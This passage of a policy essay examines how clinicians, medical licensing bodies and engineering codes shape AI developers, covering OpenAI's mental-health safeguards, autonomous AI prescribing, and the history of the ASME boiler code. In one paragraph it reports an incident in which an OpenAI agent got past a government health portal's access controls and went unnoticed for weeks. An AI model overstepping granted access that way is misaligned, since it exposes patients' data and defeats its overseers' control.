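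OpenAI then measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often the new model's replies in live traffic broke its guides, compared with those of its August 2025 model. Clinicians compared the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model. An automated grader scored the new model and its predecessor on difficult test conversations.

| Conversations about | Share of weekly users, estimated | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | Automated score, before and after |
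|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved, which is decent evidence that the clinicians' work affected the product. The clinicians' ratings show the smallest gains, and the new model still gave roughly five or six bad replies for every ten bad replies from GPT-4o. The columns can't be compared directly because the baselines and conversations differ. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also warns that the tests used cases the existing models were handling badly, so the scores don't show how the models perform in ordinary chats.

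These figures measure whether replies matched OpenAI's guides, not whether users did better afterwards. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, about halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. A company would therefore have trouble finding a single clinical standard to follow.

The small percentages also cover many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week were having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

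### When the advisers objected

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing, most of them academics in psychology, psychiatry and related fields. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says they will advise and ask questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Individual members had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents.

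Hours after the announcement, the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. Its members warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would almost certainly get in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point the company's age-checking system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify some 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI continued work on the feature.

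In late March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several causes. Engineers had trouble keeping illegal material out of the model's output, employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and at least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. Investors thought the gain was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and The Next Web suggests their objection may have been decisive. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

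The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but it is doubtful that their advice alone produced it. OpenAI had their unanimous view and carried on for months, stopping only when people who could cost it money shared the concern. This fits the sceptical school that Haas described, in which leaders follow expert advice when it serves ends they already have. But the advice may have helped the others to object, because once the Journal had reported it, investors and reporters could cite the company's own experts. A council with a right to publish its objections could have made them public without a leak.

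The few episodes on record suggest that clinicians without a veto can change how a feature works, as with the parental controls and the replies to people in distress, but have much less say over whether the company builds it. All the episodes happened at one company, and most are known through its own posts or unnamed insiders.

Advising can also make a profession less independent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* that the association, which had warned regulators about chatbots 18 months earlier, would help it with guidance for parents, clinicians and schools. The announcement gave no terms, such as whether money changes hands or whether the association may publish criticism of ChatGPT. It quotes Sara Johansen as OpenAI's head of mental health and wellbeing product policy. A Stanford expert of that name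 was one of the council's original eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, so she has apparently moved from advising the company to working for it. Such a move can put a clinician closer to decisions, but it leaves one fewer expert outside the company.

Outside testing is still necessary. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found that promised safeguards for teenagers were not working as described.

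### Knowing the harm without knowing the machine

Doctors can have standing on AI's harms to bodies and minds without special knowledge of how AI causes them, as the nuclear case shows. The Boston doctors did not know how to build a bomb. They relied on physicists and government planners for the blast and burn effects, which neither group disputed, and added what they knew about burns, blood supplies and hospital beds. Doctors can also sometimes identify a harm before anyone knows its mechanism. In 1950 the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients, long before biologists could explain the link.

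The objection is stronger for chatbots, because clinicians have not yet made that kind of comparison. A delusion in a ChatGPT user could have many causes, whereas strontium-90 in a tooth had only one plausible source. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide (about 0.33%), far more than the 0.07% of weekly users whose chats suggested psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure therefore can't show whether the chatbot makes people ill, attracts people who are already ill, or has so many users that some are bound to be ill. The clinicians' case reports are a good reason to investigate, and the court cases may establish cause for particular people. To learn how often chatbots make people ill, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots differently.

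The American Psychological Association's advisory blames secrecy for part of this ignorance, but it goes too far in arguing that undisclosed training data preclude systematic evaluation of the models. A trial can show whether a drug harms patients without the investigators knowing how the factory makes it, and a trial of a chatbot could do the same. Conversation records, shared with users' consent, and a model that stays the same until the study ends would be more useful to researchers, and the companies control both.

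Doctors have a narrower claim to credibility on catastrophic risk. They can credibly describe what an engineered epidemic would do to hospitals, and explain that nobody could treat the victims fast enough. They have no such authority on whether a model would help someone make the pathogen, or whether the model would escape its developers' control. The Boston doctors could take their scenario from a congressional record that few people contested. Armitage's letter instead relies on an incident that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a government health data portal and its developer noticed only weeks later. The incident was a real failure of control in a medical setting, but arguing from it to a catastrophe requires a forecast about AI, and a medical degree does not make anyone better at forecasting AI.

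## Control of practice: medical licensing and AI that treats patients

The clinicians who advised OpenAI had no veto, because the company could lawfully release a chatbot without them. But every American state allows only licensed people to treat patients, so a company that wants to sell an AI doctor has to stay outside the legal definition of medicine or persuade the state to change its rules.

### How a licence works

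State legislatures pass medical practice acts, which usually define medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease. Each act creates a medical board, made up mostly of physicians, that licenses applicants who have earned a medical degree, passed a national examination and completed at least a year of supervised hospital training. The Supreme Court upheld medical licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), partly because few patients can judge a doctor's learning for themselves.

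Anyone who practises medicine without a licence commits a crime. In California, the penalty can be a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000. Prosecutors don't have to show that a patient was harmed, because the unlicensed practice is itself the offence.

A licensed physician can also lose the right to practise. When a complaint arrives, the board investigates, and if it finds enough evidence, it files charges and holds a hearing. It can then reprimand the physician or restrict, suspend or revoke the licence, and the physician can appeal to a court. Hospitals and other states' boards can learn of serious penalties from a national data bank. The process is weakest at the start, because boards mostly wait for complaints and patients often can't tell that a doctor has made a mistake.

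Pharmacists and insurers rely on the licence too. A pharmacist may not dispense a prescription drug without an order from someone legally allowed to prescribe, and insurers rarely pay for treatment by anyone else. However good a company's software is, it can't get a patient a blood-pressure pill until the state authorizes it to prescribe. No other profession has such strong control over any use of AI, because licensing applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

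*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that software giving advice without a professional's supervision should need its own licence in advance. When a professional supervises the software, the professional's licence is enough. Discipline is harder to apply to software, because doctors behave carefully partly to avoid losing their licences, and a machine-learning system does not respond to that threat. A board could still withdraw a system's permission, but this would be a much blunter penalty than suspending one doctor because it would stop every copy at once.

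### What the physicians' organisations want

Doctors mostly like AI as a tool. In a March 2026 survey by the AMA, 81% said they used it in their work, about twice the share in 2023, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. The dispute is about software that acts without them. In October 2025 a start-up called Doctronic announced it had raised $20 million to bring an "AI doctor" to the masses. A resolution drafted by the AMA's private practice section for the association's June 2026 meeting proposed model state laws against licensing AI "providers". It cited Doctronic's announcement and the AI Medical Services Act, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank.

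At that meeting the AMA's delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. They opposed insurers replacing a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in coverage decisions, and called for audits of insurers' review tools every year and after any significant change to the model or its training data. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, reports that the AMA will lobby for laws requiring AI tools to work at the treating physician's direction. Delegates also ordered a study of licensing for autonomous AI. One resolution before the AMA was titled "Bringing Physicians' Voices to the Implementation of AI Prescribers", which suggests that some members already expected such prescribers to exist.

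In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. They accept that individual tasks will change but treat some responsibilities as lasting, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Axios). Southwick quotes a passage in which physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks for each patient.

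On 1 October the American College of Physicians published a joint statement with the AMA and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and surgeons. Its title refers to "augmented intelligence", a term the AMA promotes to emphasise that AI should assist judgement and not replace it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The College also holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions and not replace them.

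A framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own, followed later that month. Becker's Hospital Review reported its principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026). The framework sets out four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The AMA also distinguishes tools that support care from the practice of medicine, and objects to anyone calling the software a doctor.

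The October and November positions are compatible if AI can gain authority over particular tasks without legally becoming a physician. For example, a regulator could approve a system only to adjust insulin doses. The AMA has asked the FDA, which approves medical devices including some software, to match its oversight of generative AI to the risk. In an August discussion paper, the FDA went further and considered assessing such devices much as examiners assess physicians, according to Owens.

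It is also unclear who pays when autonomous software makes a mistake. Since 2019, AMA policy has held that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. The AMA's 2026 liability framework calls for clear accountability, and a companion AMA report examines what physicians should remain responsible for. *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Physicians Practice, 2026) warned that nobody has settled how practice, physician and vendor would share the blame. Doctors have an interest in shifting the cost to developers, but the policy also makes sense for patients, because a developer can fix a fault for every user.

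### Illinois restricts AI therapy and Utah allows AI renewals

In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to restrict AI in psychotherapy. Its law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and some supporting tasks, such as keeping notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material, as long as they are not presented as therapy.

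Utah did almost the opposite. Under a 2024 law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. In January 2026 the state announced that it would let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The software asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either renews the drug or passes the case to a doctor. The trial excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without prior review. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for the system.

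The review is useful but can't detect rare harms. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors at that rate. Doctronic had also reported that its software agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software makes patients healthier or that it can spot a long-standing prescription that has become dangerous.

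John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to Utah's programme with an opinion article. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* cites the association's science council, which reported that AI's full long-term effect on patients remains undetermined. That is a fair point, though it also applies to many AI tools that doctors already use. In August, Owens said autonomous care was poised to take off in Utah without much regulatory structure.

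The contrast between the two states shows that the legislature holds the licensing power. Physicians run the boards and campaign for the laws, but the legislature can change the definition of practice at any time. Congress could also weaken the profession's position. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if it had state authorisation and FDA approval. A December 2025 executive order, which the private practice resolution also cites, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't overturn Illinois's law by itself, but a lawsuit might.

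### The argument that AI will do better alone

In mid-August 2026 JAMA, the AMA's own journal, published an essay that argues against mandatory supervision. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, wrote it with his University of Pennsylvania colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, a health-technology executive. They argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

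Medical Economics and Physicians Practice describe the main studies that the essay cites:

| System and task | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, drawing out the patient's complaint | 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, naming the right diagnosis first | 377 complex cases (physicians saw 302) | 60% | 15.9% |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, average cost per case | 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
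| Cedars-Sinai's system, recommending the best treatment | 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Voice assistant, median time to the right insulin dose | Patients with type 2 diabetes | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Microsoft's system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians, but the physicians were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or the internet. That restriction makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. AMIE's comparison has a similar flaw because the doctors had to question patients by text chat. The insulin trial is closer to real care because actual patients followed the assistant's instructions at home, but it enrolled only 32 people, and the assistant applied dosing rules that clinicians had set.

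In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an AI agent manage four simulated emergencies from start to finish, and compared it with an expert emergency physician and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. They found that the agent could stabilise patients and solve complex cases. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes a study in which o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, matched or beat physicians at triage and other tasks, using material from real emergency patients. Both studies used OpenAI models that are now far behind the best available, so they probably understate what current systems can do on the same tests.

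According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the evidence did not come from real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". His objection is slightly too strong given the Cedars-Sinai and insulin studies, but he is right about most of the evidence, as the JAMA authors acknowledge. Emanuel says clinical trials are lacking because there are no rules on regulation, liability and payment.

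The essay's most important claim is that when an AI is better than a doctor, having the doctor check it makes care worse. It relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Teams of humans and AI beat the AI alone when the humans were the stronger partner, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One explanation is that experts tend to override software even after being told it is more accurate. Another is that they lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have observed in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

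For example, suppose a reviewing doctor corrects half of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrides 1 in 1,000 of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in 10,000 cases the doctor removes 500 errors and adds 9. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the doctor removes 5 errors and adds about 10, so the review does slightly more harm than good.

Two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues suggest that adding a doctor doesn't always make an AI's results much worse. In the first (2024), physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the second (2025), on decisions about how to manage patients, physicians scored 35.7% unaided and 43.0% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Adding a doctor to GPT-4 therefore lowered the score by 16 points in diagnosis but by only 0.7 points in management. The trials used six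 and five written cases, respectively, so neither is conclusive. A rule could also require supervision without letting doctors override every decision, by sending them only uncertain or dangerous cases, as Utah's programme partly does.

Whyte replied to the essay that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to treat them with a language model. Neither argument addresses the essay's numbers. Laboratory technicians perform tests without a medical licence, but the essay is about diagnosis and prescribing, which are central to the legal definition of medicine. The AMA could reply more strongly by arguing that somebody must answer for a decision, and that so far only the physician can.

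### Patients or incomes?

Critics of licensing, most famously the economist Milton Friedman, argue that doctors use it to limit competition. They can cite the 1943 Supreme Court decision that upheld the AMA's criminal conviction for obstructing a prepaid health plan in Washington, D.C., that employed doctors on salary. At the June 2026 meeting, the AMA also strengthened its opposition to corporate control of medicine and affirmed its support for physician ownership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. That policy may keep investors out of clinical decisions, but it also protects doctors who own practices.

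Research suggests that licensing sometimes protects patients and sometimes raises prices without making care safer. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that American laws from 1900 to 1940 requiring midwives to hold a licence cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that state restrictions on what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) could do without a doctor raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, with no detectable gain in safety. But Chan and Chen (2022) found that when nurse practitioners replaced doctors in veterans' emergency departments, preventable hospital admissions rose by about 20%. Licensing seems most valuable where the work is difficult and the untrained alternative is bad. These results are weak evidence about AI, which may be a better alternative than unlicensed midwives or nurse practitioners.

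A more direct test is whether the AMA would accept autonomous AI if trials showed that it was safer. If patients' safety were its only motive, it would do so given strong enough evidence. The October principle that AI must earn its authority implies that it would, but the June policy that AI should always remain an assistive tool implies that it wouldn't. Income probably explains part of the June policy. The policy on insurers looks much less self-serving, because patients whose insurer denies care also need to know the reason. Writers on the other side have interests too, as Medical Economics notes: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

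### What antitrust law forbids

American courts have long worried about the same conflict of interest. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless design and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a profession can't justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition is dangerous. A society can still adopt ethical rules that make competition fairer, such as a ban on deceptive claims.

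The AMA could therefore safely tell members to disclose their use of AI software or to check the evidence for it, but a rule against working with companies that sell autonomous AI would be riskier. The AMA once had a similar rule against associating with chiropractors. In 1990, after more than a decade of litigation, an appeals court confirmed that this boycott had been illegal. The AMA said it had acted out of concern for patients, but the trial judge found it had not shown that a less restrictive approach, such as public education, would have failed. Professional societies can also be liable for what their volunteers do in their name, as an engineering society was in the 1982 *Hydrolevel* case.

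State boards have more protection, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own decisions. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) limited that protection. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and the board had sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Active supervision requires a state official to review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto them.

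A medical board that sent such letters to an AI company would therefore need an official to approve them. A similar dispute has already arisen over telemedicine. When Texas's medical board required doctors to examine new patients in person before prescribing by phone, Teladoc sued in 2015, and a federal judge blocked the rule. Texas changed its law in 2017 and Teladoc dropped the case. Physicians face much less legal risk when they lobby a legislature to pass the restriction itself, since antitrust law protects lobbying. Illinois largely avoids the antitrust problem by having a statute and a state department to enforce it.

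### What free speech protects

Much of medicine, and nearly all of psychotherapy, consists of talk. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who wanted to offer such talk therapy, sued. A federal appeals court treated the ban as regulating professional conduct. In March 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by 8 votes to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question.

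*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, written before this ruling, argues that the same speech rules should apply to human and AI advisers. Under those rules, advice that falls below the profession's standard would have no constitutional protection from a malpractice suit. *Chiles* leaves malpractice suits in place but makes it harder for a state to use licensing rules to dictate which side of a contested question an adviser may take. If a state ordered medical chatbots to endorse one view of gender treatment, the developer could cite the case to challenge the order.

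Illinois's restriction is easier to defend because it applies to AI therapy regardless of what the software advises. A company could still argue that a ban on therapeutic conversation is a ban on speech. That argument depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case, that Character.AI's output did. Rules against calling software a doctor are probably the easiest to defend, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the rule.

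### Why the licence does not reach a model's release

State medical licensing laws apply when someone diagnoses or treats a particular person, or claims to be qualified to do so. Training a general model and putting it online therefore isn't the practice of medicine, even if the model contains more medical knowledge than most doctors have. Publishers can likewise sell medical textbooks to anyone. A chatbot is somewhere between a textbook and a doctor, because it applies general knowledge to the symptoms a user types in.

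OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The United States has about one million licensed physicians, so no medical board could have doctors review more than a small fraction of those conversations. OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, and the company says its health features do not replace diagnosis or treatment. This wording helps a company stay outside the legal definition of practicing medicine, although people can use the answers as they would a doctor's advice.

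Even a strict state law on medical AI would cover only one use of a model. If every state copied Illinois's ban on AI therapy and extended it to all medical advice, developers could block health questions or send users to a clinic, and still release the same model to write software, run businesses and search for security flaws. The most feared misuses, such as attacks on computer networks, involve no patients. The engineers who built the model also hold no medical licence that a board could revoke, which is one reason some reformers want to license AI developers.

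Physicians can still influence developers as customers. A hospital could refuse to buy a system unless the vendor reports errors, announces model changes in advance and keeps the tested version available. If enough hospitals insisted, a developer might find it cheaper to offer the same terms to everyone. But the developer could also decline to sell to hospitals and release the model anyway.

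## Technical codes that become law: engineers from boilers to AI

Hospitals can set terms only for developers that want to sell to them. Engineers have set terms for every maker of a dangerous machine by writing safety codes that legislatures then made compulsory. Their best-known success is the American code for steam boilers.

### Explosions before the code

A boiler heats water in a closed vessel, so the steam presses hard on the plates. If a seam gives way, much of the hot water turns to steam at once and the vessel bursts. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881) printed an insurer's records of 170 explosions in the United States during 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555.

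The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first met that same year. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, so at least 1 boiler in 500 exploded each year. In the early 1900s, 300 to 400 violent explosions killed 400 to 500 people each year, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California state safety engineer.

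Engineers already knew a good deal about preventing boiler explosions. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company's standards for building boilers to 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. But no state required anyone to follow them, and the explosions continued.

### From a shoe factory to a national code

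On 20 March 1905 an old reserve boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer distrusted it but had connected it that morning for extra steam. The boiler tore through four wooden storeys, the floors collapsed on the workers, and broken gas lines fed the fire, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The disaster killed 58 people and injured at least 117. The New England Historical Society explains that the boiler's plates overlapped at riveted seams called lap joints, where one plate can hide a crack in the other from an inspector.

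In 1906, a boiler exploded in another shoe factory, in Lynn. According to ASME, the two disasters led the governor to demand prompt action in his inaugural address. A 1907 law created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, and ASME's *Engineering History* dates the board's published rules to 1908. Ohio, Michigan and some cities then wrote their own codes.

The central number in these codes was the factor of safety, which is the pressure at which a boiler should burst divided by the highest pressure at which its owner may run it. Jurisdictions chose different factors. In figures Cook collected for 1921, a lap-seamed boiler more than 20 years old needed a factor of 4.5 in Ohio and 6 in Massachusetts. Such a boiler, if expected to burst at 450 pounds per square inch (psi), could run at 100 psi in Ohio but only 75 in Massachusetts. Makers of new boilers also had to satisfy each state separately, which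 was expensive. According to Brennan, the chairman of a society that campaigned for uniform laws had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps.

In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single national boiler code. ASME notes that he also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had sat on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Its other members included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. Several railroad managers opposed the project, as did some manufacturers, including a Philadelphia engineer who accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

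ASME published its boiler code in 1915 as a 114-page book, which had no legal force until a state adopted it. California consulted committees of manufacturers, insurers, boiler users, city officials and unions, then printed the whole code in its safety orders, which took effect in January 1917. The state's largest boiler maker built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply, although Western manufacturers had feared losing their market to Eastern rivals. Demand during the First World War probably explains some of the growth.

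States also needed inspectors who would apply the code in the same way, so in December 1919 Ohio's chief inspector and six colleagues founded the National Board. Inspectors had to pass its examination to be commissioned. After a commissioned inspector had inspected a boiler built to the code, the manufacturer stamped it and registered it with the board, so that officials elsewhere could accept it on sight. By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers had its stamp.

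Many inspectors worked for insurance companies, and California accepted their inspections in place of its own. An insurer has a reason to hire strict inspectors because it pays when a boiler explodes. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, Fitch put the cost of inspection at around half of boiler insurers' premium income.

By 1970, 42 states had adopted the code's rules for power boilers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust complaint, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1970). South Carolina was the last state without a boiler law. Its legislators introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and businesses that used the equipment opposed them. Supporters lacked accident figures because, without a law, nobody had to report accidents. A bill became law in May 2005, after its sponsors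 dropped all regulation of pressure vessels (tanks that hold pressure without a fire) and a boiler explosion killed an operator in the state capital.

### How much safer, and why

Boilers and pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America from 1992 to 2001, according to National Board figures in ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002). Pressure vessels accounted for 64 of the deaths, which leaves 63 for boilers, or about six a year. Annual boiler deaths had therefore fallen by more than 98% since the early 1900s, while the US population had more than tripled.

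The code does not account for the whole fall in deaths. Insurers had inspected boilers since 1866, and between 1906 and 1915 their inspectors found about 1.7 million defects, just over a tenth of them dangerous. The federal government began regulating locomotive boilers shortly before the First World War, and Fitch saw fewer locomotive explosions within a year or two. New laws made employers compensate injured workers. Steel replaced wrought iron, factories bought electricity instead of making steam, and in the 1930s manufacturers began to X-ray welded drums and fit reliable flame controls. The figures can't show how quickly deaths fell after states adopted the code, because they come from two periods about 90 years apart.

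The causes of recent accidents are better evidence that the code works. Human oversight or ignorance, such as letting the water run low, poor maintenance or a bad repair, caused 83% of the accidents from 1992 to 2001. Faulty design and construction, which the code controls most directly, can have caused at most about a sixth.

Boilers suited a written code because engineers could calculate when one would burst. The highest pressure allowed for a cylindrical boiler is

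P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the radius and F the factor of safety. Take steel with a strength of 55,000 psi, a half-inch plate, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 36 inches. The boiler should burst at about 611 psi, so with a factor of 5 its owner may run it at 122 psi. Any inspector with a ruler and the steel maker's figures could check the answer.

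Failures were also frequent and obvious, and investigators could often find the plate that had torn. Thousands of boilers had the same plates, rivets and seams, so a lesson from one applied to the rest. Established manufacturers could save money if one set of rules replaced many. Without that commercial interest, the engineers might have waited much longer for their law, as South Carolina's experience suggests.

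### Capture: the Hydrolevel case

Once buyers treat a code as the test of safety, the people who interpret it can ruin a competitor. The standard example is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes the case from the point of view of a lawyer for another engineering society.

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode. ASME's code therefore required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel before the water fell below the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. In 1971 a new company, Hydrolevel, won a major customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of these devices. Hydrolevel's version included a short delay so that bubbles and surges would not shut the boiler down needlessly.

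John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford insurance company. Together they drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's boiler committee, not knowing who had written the letter, passed it to Hardin to answer. The rules let him reply without consulting his subcommittee if he called the reply unofficial. He wrote that such devices gave "no positive assurance" against dangerously low water, and the reply went out on ASME's letterhead.

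McDonnell & Miller showed the letter to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. ASME issued a correction months later, saying that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time, but many buyers still doubted the product. James's part came out at a Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel sued, though it went bankrupt before the trial. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it should not be held responsible for volunteers acting without its permission. The Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3, according to Ballotpedia's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp*, because the volunteers had appeared to act with the society's authority. The judgment cost ASME $4.5 million.

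A balanced committee, the usual protection against capture, would not have helped here because the text of the code was sound. James and Hardin exploited the later step of interpreting the code, when one man could answer a question alone. Hoke reports that ASME and other standards bodies have since begun requiring consensus on interpretations too.

Members can also use the stamp to exclude competitors. In a 1970 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that ASME and the National Board had refused their stamps to manufacturers outside the United States and Canada since at least 1949. Many states and buyers required the stamps, so a foreign company that met every technical requirement still could not sell to them. Seven of the nine members of the boiler committee's executive committee worked for American boiler makers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them. ASME opened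 its accreditation to foreign manufacturers in 1972.

### Who writes the codes for AI

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the professional society most like ASME in AI. According to Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015 and then turned to technical standards. Volunteers, who join IEEE's working groups as individuals, wrote IEEE 7000 (2021), a procedure for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into design requirements. Related standards cover transparency and bias. National engineering unions made a similar attempt. The IT University of Copenhagen's *Nordic engineers' stand on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* describes a 2018 workshop where engineers from five countries drew up guidelines for ethical AI. They warned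 that such efforts need strong institutional backing.

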